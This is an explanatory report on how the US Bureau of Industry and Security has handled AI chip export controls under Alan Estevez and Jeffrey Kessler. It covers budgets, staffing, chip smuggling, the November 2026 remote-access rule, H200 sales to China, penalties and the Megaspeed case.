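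The bureau had 150 enforcement agents for more than 30 million export transactions a year, or one for every 200,000. The job was less difficult than that ratio suggests, because most exports need no licence and agents concentrate on suspicious ones. Still, Estevez noted that Homeland Security Investigations, another federal agency, had more agents in Tampa, Florida, than BIS had worldwide.

Staff handled licences on a system from 2006 and investigations on one from 2008. Estevez could not run a search for the licences a company had received before or after BIS put it on the Entity List. Staff had to find them by hand, so congressional requests for this data also took up their time.

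Two of Estevez's figures need qualifying. The number of applications was no longer rising. BIS processed 41,446 in fiscal 2021, by Wolf's count, and reported 38,398 for 2023. Estevez also described funding for the bureau's core functions as flat since 2010 after inflation, but Wolf said the bureau's budget "grew materially" under the first Trump administration. Estevez's measure leaves out money for newer work such as screening foreign technology.

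For fiscal 2025 the bureau sought $223.4 million, up from $191 million, and 611 positions instead of 585. WTTL pointed out that a single F-35 fighter cost the government around $109 million. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2025 President's Budget Request* (2024), the new spending went to five purposes:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Work under President Biden's executive order on AI | $8.9 million |
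| International export-control policy | $8.0 million |
| Enforcement, including officers in Finland, Taiwan and Latin America | $8.0 million |
| Expertise on technologies, markets and trade | $4.0 million |
| First step in replacing the old computer systems | $3.5 million |

The request was modest given the bureau's problems. Inflation would add another $18.2 million to its costs, which BIS planned to cover with cuts elsewhere. Those included about $5.3 million from other computing and telecoms work, more than the $3.5 million it wanted for the new systems. The $3.5 million would pay for a team, a list of requirements and the start of a design, so the old systems would still have been in use when Estevez left office even if Congress had approved everything.

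Congress approved none of the increase. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had urged House appropriators to fund the request in full (ARI, 2024), but the budget appears to have stayed at $191 million, based on a comparison in Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). In his last week, Estevez was still asking for a new computer system, more agents and licensing officers, and software to trace supply chains. He said he could also use AI for the work, and that the intelligence agencies needed more people looking at technology too.

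### Money or culture?

Other former officials thought more money would not fix the bureau's problems. At a House hearing in May 2023, Nazak Nikakhtar, once the bureau's acting head, called for "a complete culture shift" among its licensing staff, whom she considered too friendly to business. Steve Coonen, formerly of the Pentagon, said the government would "rubber stamp" exports of militarily useful technology unless it had specific signs of diversion, which were extremely hard to get. Export Compliance Daily reported their testimony in *BIS Needs More Resources, 'Culture Shift,' House Subcommittee Hears*. McCaul's majority reached a similar conclusion in December 2023.

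Wolf told the same hearing that Congress should at least double the bureau's budget. He rejected the idea that a lenient BIS was overriding the other departments, which escalated only 80 cases to the panel of assistant secretaries in fiscal 2021. He thought critics who disliked the results should change the written licensing policy instead of blaming the staff who applied it.

Wolf's last point is persuasive for AI chips, where BIS had already written a presumption of denial into the rules, which left staff less room to be lenient. Coonen's criticism is stronger for goods that BIS still judged case by case, because more licensing officers would not have helped much if they kept approving whatever they could not prove dangerous.

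Money was also not the bureau's only constraint, since a tougher policy improved its access in China without a larger budget. China had long been slow to let American officials check how buyers were using controlled goods. In October 2022 BIS began moving to restrict companies whose governments did not schedule a check within 60 days, and to add them to the Entity List after 120 days. Beijing then scheduled checks faster, and BIS completed 116 in China in fiscal 2023.

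### Smuggling and remote access

Estevez told The Wire China that about 175 federal officers could not stop smugglers from diverting chips made and legally sold abroad. He did not think posting more officers in China would help much, because the chips had to be intercepted before they got there.

He nevertheless doubted that smuggling could supply enough chips to matter, saying that "a little drip here, a little drip there" would not break the wall. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points to a much larger flow. It estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's compute and 13 times the basic cap that the AI diffusion rule would have set for a middle-group country over three years.

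Epoch's range is wide because successful smuggling leaves few records, but the low end is based on indictments and press investigations. Customs data also suggest a large smuggling trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Estevez's argument is stronger if "enough" means enough to match America. Epoch AI judged in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* that smuggling was unlikely to add up to the millions of chips China would need to come close to the big American cloud companies. But an army may need far fewer, as his own bureau had assumed in its earlier controls. Feith cited a Reuters report that two Chinese universities close to the army had bought servers from Super Micro, an American manufacturer. Such a purchase hardly affects the national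 total, but it is the kind of sale Estevez said he wanted to prevent.

Estevez considered remote access the riskier gap. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia, the Gulf or even Virginia, generally without breaking the law. More agents would not help, because there is no crime to investigate until the government writes a rule. No public count shows how much compute Chinese companies rent this way, so outsiders cannot verify his ranking of the two problems.

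His bureau was slow to act on cloud rentals. Its 2025 budget request included $3.3 million and seven staff to write and run rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who might train dangerous models. Through these rules, BIS would have learned who was renting but not blocked any rentals. BIS first restricted some rentals in the diffusion rule, which it issued a week before the Biden administration ended. The Trump administration dropped that restriction and had offered no replacement by June 2026, according to Feith.

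## How has Jeffrey Kessler run the bureau differently?

Jeffrey Kessler is a trade lawyer who worked on tariff enforcement at the Commerce Department during the first Trump administration. The Senate confirmed him as under secretary in March 2025, and he still held the post in early December 2026. His bureau has imposed much larger penalties than it did in Estevez's last year, and he has asked Congress for far more money. The bureau has also opened the way for China to buy better AI chips, and it took 18 months to replace the AI diffusion rule, though several of the biggest decisions during his tenure were not his.

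### Eighteen months without a replacement

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the diffusion rule, BIS announced that Kessler had told his staff not to enforce it. The bureau argued that the rule would stifle American innovation, burden companies with new requirements and damage relations with the countries it treated as second-tier. It promised a replacement. That day it also warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could break U.S. rules, but it put no general limit on renting American chips to Chinese companies.

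The diffusion rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until November 2026. Some of its provisions had written earlier BIS guidance into law, and companies could not be sure which of those provisions still applied, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Shelving the diffusion rule also left a gap in the foundry due diligence rule, which presumes that advanced chips made for unvetted designers are controlled AI chips. Whether those chips need a licence depends on where they are going, and without the diffusion rule, exports to most countries did not need one. A Taiwanese foundry could therefore deliver presumed AI chips to an unvetted designer in Singapore without a licence, as long as it did not know that the designer had a Chinese parent company.

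### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, formally rescinded the diffusion rule and introduced new controls. An exporter now needs a licence to send AI chips to an overseas data centre if it knows that the centre will supply a "significant" amount of compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a U.S. arms embargo. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" instead of "AI" because of an executive order.

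"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also covers changes of use, so an operator that starts renting this much compute to Chinese companies after buying the chips needs a licence. BIS reviews applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts a user sees, saying they do not pose the same threat.

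The new rule's threshold is low. The diffusion rule limited rentals only for training models that took more than a set number of operations, initially 10^26. At their full advertised 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would need more than four years to perform that many. The new rule therefore covers many rentals too small to train a leading model but large enough to run one.

The rule still has gaps. A Chinese company could apparently rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected data centres. This would work poorly for training a large model, because training needs linked chips, but it would work for running finished models. The recommender exemption is also hard to police, because the same chips can train a language model. And because the rule applies to overseas data centres, it appears not to cover rentals inside the United States. Even so, it goes much further than anything Estevez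 issued on remote access, which he considered a greater risk than smuggling.

BIS also began requiring a licence for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it saw an unacceptable risk of diversion. Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

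BIS removed some of the ways foundries can overcome the presumption when the designer is in a country where AI chips require a licence. Together with the licences for Southeast Asia, this closes much of the gap that opened in May 2025. A front company in a country with no licence requirement could still exploit the rest of it.

Reports differ on when the rule starts. BIS announced it on 15 November and filed it the next day, and it took effect on publication, 19 November. Data centres already renting significant compute to the affected companies have 90 days from that date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Some shipments already on their way had a 30-day grace period, and the public can comment until 19 January. Morrison Foerster considers some of the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so operators may also face disputes over past business.

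| | AI diffusion rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Where AI chips need a licence | Worldwide, with exemptions | Countries covered before the diffusion rule, plus five more |
| Cap on each country | 790 million TPP over three years for the middle group | None |
| American cloud companies | With multi-country approval, at least half of their AI compute at home and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-group country | Exempt from the five-country licence, with reporting |
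| Renting to Chinese companies | Limits on training the largest models, for some data centres | Licence above 12 million TPP |
| Closed model weights | Licence for the most advanced | No control |

All five countries had been in the diffusion rule's middle group, as had Switzerland and Poland, which are not on the new list. Kessler's bureau criticised second-tier treatment of friendly countries in May 2025 and still applies it, but to far fewer of them and for a stated reason. American cloud companies gain the most, because they no longer face limits on where they build. But BIS has given up its say over where most of the world's large AI clusters go, and has dropped its control on model weights.

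### Better chips for China

Kessler's bureau began by tightening the controls on China. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20, a chip designed to fall just below the 2023 limits, would need a licence. In July Nvidia said the government had assured it of licences, and in August President Trump announced that the company would give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. In December he said he would also allow sales of the much more powerful H200.

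In January 2026, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales to China of chips no more powerful than the H200. The exporter must show that the sales will not cause a shortage for American customers, and its sales of any chip to China may not exceed half its American sales of that chip. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export, and the buyer must have procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. The government also charges a 25 per cent tariff on the chips.

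These terms could limit the number of chips and make them easier to trace, but they do little about Estevez's original worry that BIS could not tell what a Chinese buyer would do with a chip.

In *Scoop*, a report for the news site Axios on 11 November, Caputo and Curi (2026) wrote that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had largely persuaded Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that selling China less powerful chips was good for national security. In this view, sales discourage China from developing alternatives and keep it dependent on the United States. Estevez called the dependence argument specious, saying that China buys chips only until its own companies can supply them.

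Nvidia's former dominance in China gives the administration's argument some support. But the argument works only if Beijing lets companies buy the chips, and according to Feith, none of the H200s had arrived by April 2026. The argument also doesn't resolve Estevez's military objection, because an army that depends on American chips can still use them. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who now chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, compared such sales to selling China F-35 fighters.

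Kessler testified before Mast's committee in July 2026, at a hearing on his budget and "the AI Arms Race". He did not mention the H200 or its shipments in his prepared testimony.

### The affiliates rule

In September 2025 BIS went further than Estevez had been willing to go on the Entity List by automatically extending its restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. Exporters could no longer assume that an unlisted subsidiary was unrestricted. They had to trace their customers' owners, which can be difficult in China.

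Estevez's own checklist included how the other country would retaliate, and China responded to the rule by expanding its restrictions on rare earths in October. After Trump and President Xi Jinping reached a truce, BIS suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November 2025, six weeks after issuing it. The rule closed a real loophole, but the administration suspended it to get relief from China's countermeasures.

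### Penalties, money and staff

Kessler's main claim to have improved on Estevez rests on enforcement. In his July testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), he reported that penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. He said that companies had previously seen export controls as a cost of doing business and that officials had been rubber-stamping licences.

The figures depend heavily on using 2024 as the starting point. In April 2023, under Estevez, Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling hard drives to Huawei. That settlement equalled 93 per cent of the bureau's total for 2025. In a joint statement in November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) called the change an eighteen-fold increase "over the Biden administration". That is wrong, because the figure compares Trump's first year back only with Biden's last, which leaves out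 the Seagate settlement.

A year's total can depend on a few large settlements. Kessler named three from the previous 12 months: $252 million from Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment, $95 million from Cadence over chip-design software and $36 million from Bosch over microelectronics and car software. Investigators had begun looking at Applied Materials and Cadence before he took office, though his bureau deserves credit for finishing the cases. None of the three concerned AI chips. Criminal prosecutions are better evidence of enforcement on those chips, and the two departments said prosecutors had charged 17 people in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations under Trump.

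BIS has become less helpful to companies trying to follow the rules. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that government training and outreach slowed as fines rose. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) also found that the department was engaging less with industry. This matters more since the November rule, under which BIS expects a data-centre operator to work out who ultimately owns its customers and whether its sites count as linked.

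Kessler agrees with Estevez that the bureau has too few people. For fiscal 2027 he asked Congress to raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million and the number of enforcement positions from 299 to 669. He also wanted 65 enforcement officials abroad, up from 25. The $179 million increase for enforcement alone was more than five times the increase Estevez had sought for the entire bureau in fiscal 2025. Kessler asked for less for engineers and other technical experts ($11.7 million and 38 positions) than for investigations that support tariffs ($20 million), which now compete with export controls for the bureau's attention.

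In March 2025, the month Kessler was confirmed, the White House budget office withheld $20 million that Congress had intended for the bureau, or 10.5 per cent of its budget. Senators from both parties objected, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*, and a group of Democrats called the decision illegal. For fiscal 2026 Congress gave the bureau about $235 million, up from $191 million.

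More money may not fix the department's problems with its staff. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, some former Commerce officials described Lutnick's tenure as one of "chaos" and "micromanaging" and alleged that the department failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling. Former officials may have grievances, but experienced licensing officers and agents are hard to replace quickly, however much money Congress provides.

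### Who makes the decisions?

BIS took the unusual step of publicly disclaiming authorship of its own November rule, which it said was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Estevez had discussed individual parameters with the White House, but his bureau wrote the rules and he defended them afterwards.

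Four days before that announcement, Caputo and Curi reported that Lutnick was stalling action against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Unnamed sources told them that Trump had approved action in May, in August and on 5 November, that Lutnick feared a trade war, and that Kessler had also resisted. A Commerce spokesperson denied their report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick, but would not immediately comment on the rest of the account.

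The sources may have wanted to blame Commerce for a delay that embarrassed the whole administration, but Bessent made a similar complaint openly two days later. He said the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the U.S. Trade Representative had for months favoured restricting Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, according to the Associated Press's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). "Commerce has the pen," he said, as quoted in Lotz's *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (2026).

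Commerce can cause such a delay even when the other departments have a majority, because it decides which companies come up for an Entity List vote.

Kessler himself gave the order not to enforce the diffusion rule and argued to Congress for a larger enforcement arm. Trump decided to allow sales of the H200, and the affiliates rule lapsed because of his truce with Xi. The Treasury and the National Security Council took charge of the November rule. Kessler's part in the Megaspeed case is harder to establish.

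### The Megaspeed case

Commerce opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, while Estevez ran BIS. According to the two departments, investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its sales to the company, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

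Press reports allege that Nvidia influenced the bureau's handling of the Megaspeed investigation. Nvidia's general counsel called Kessler in late summer 2025, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Nvidia Intervened in US Government Probe* (Yildirim, 2026). BIS staff were then reportedly restricted in investigating Megaspeed and had to send all requests to Nvidia through Kessler. The New York Times reported that the lawyer had contacted investigators in August and cited Kessler's permission, according to *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (Public Trust Tracker, 2026).

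Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". Its officials deny that the senior official told investigators to share information with Nvidia or interfered in the case, according to the Taiwanese news report *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026). Megaspeed denies breaking the law, and prosecutors have announced no charges.

The official timeline neither confirms nor rules out interference. The departments gave no date for the transfer to Justice and did not address the reported contact between Nvidia's lawyer and Kessler. Bloomberg and the Times reported that Justice had asked for the change, which would be an ordinary reason for BIS to step back from a criminal case. But it would not explain any requirement that requests to Nvidia go through the under secretary.

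A criminal investigation also doesn't fully explain why Megaspeed stayed off the Entity List, because officials need only specific facts showing a significant risk, not proof of a crime, to list a company. Kessler received repeated warnings about Megaspeed in meetings of deputies, according to sources cited in *Scoop*, another Axios report (Curi and Caputo, 2026). BIS finally listed Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand in late November 2026, with a presumption of denial. It cited a risk of diversion without stating that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). The bureau named three Megaspeed companies separately, which is similar to how Estevez had thought it should handle affiliates.

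Mast has accused Kessler of helping Nvidia evade the controls and of having "outsourced" his oversight to the company. Commerce disputed this, saying Kessler had made the controls "stronger than ever before" (Caputo and Curi, 2026, *Top Republican alleges larger Nvidia China scandal*). It cited the rise in penalties as evidence, but that does not address an accusation about one company. Lutnick has agreed to testify publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026).
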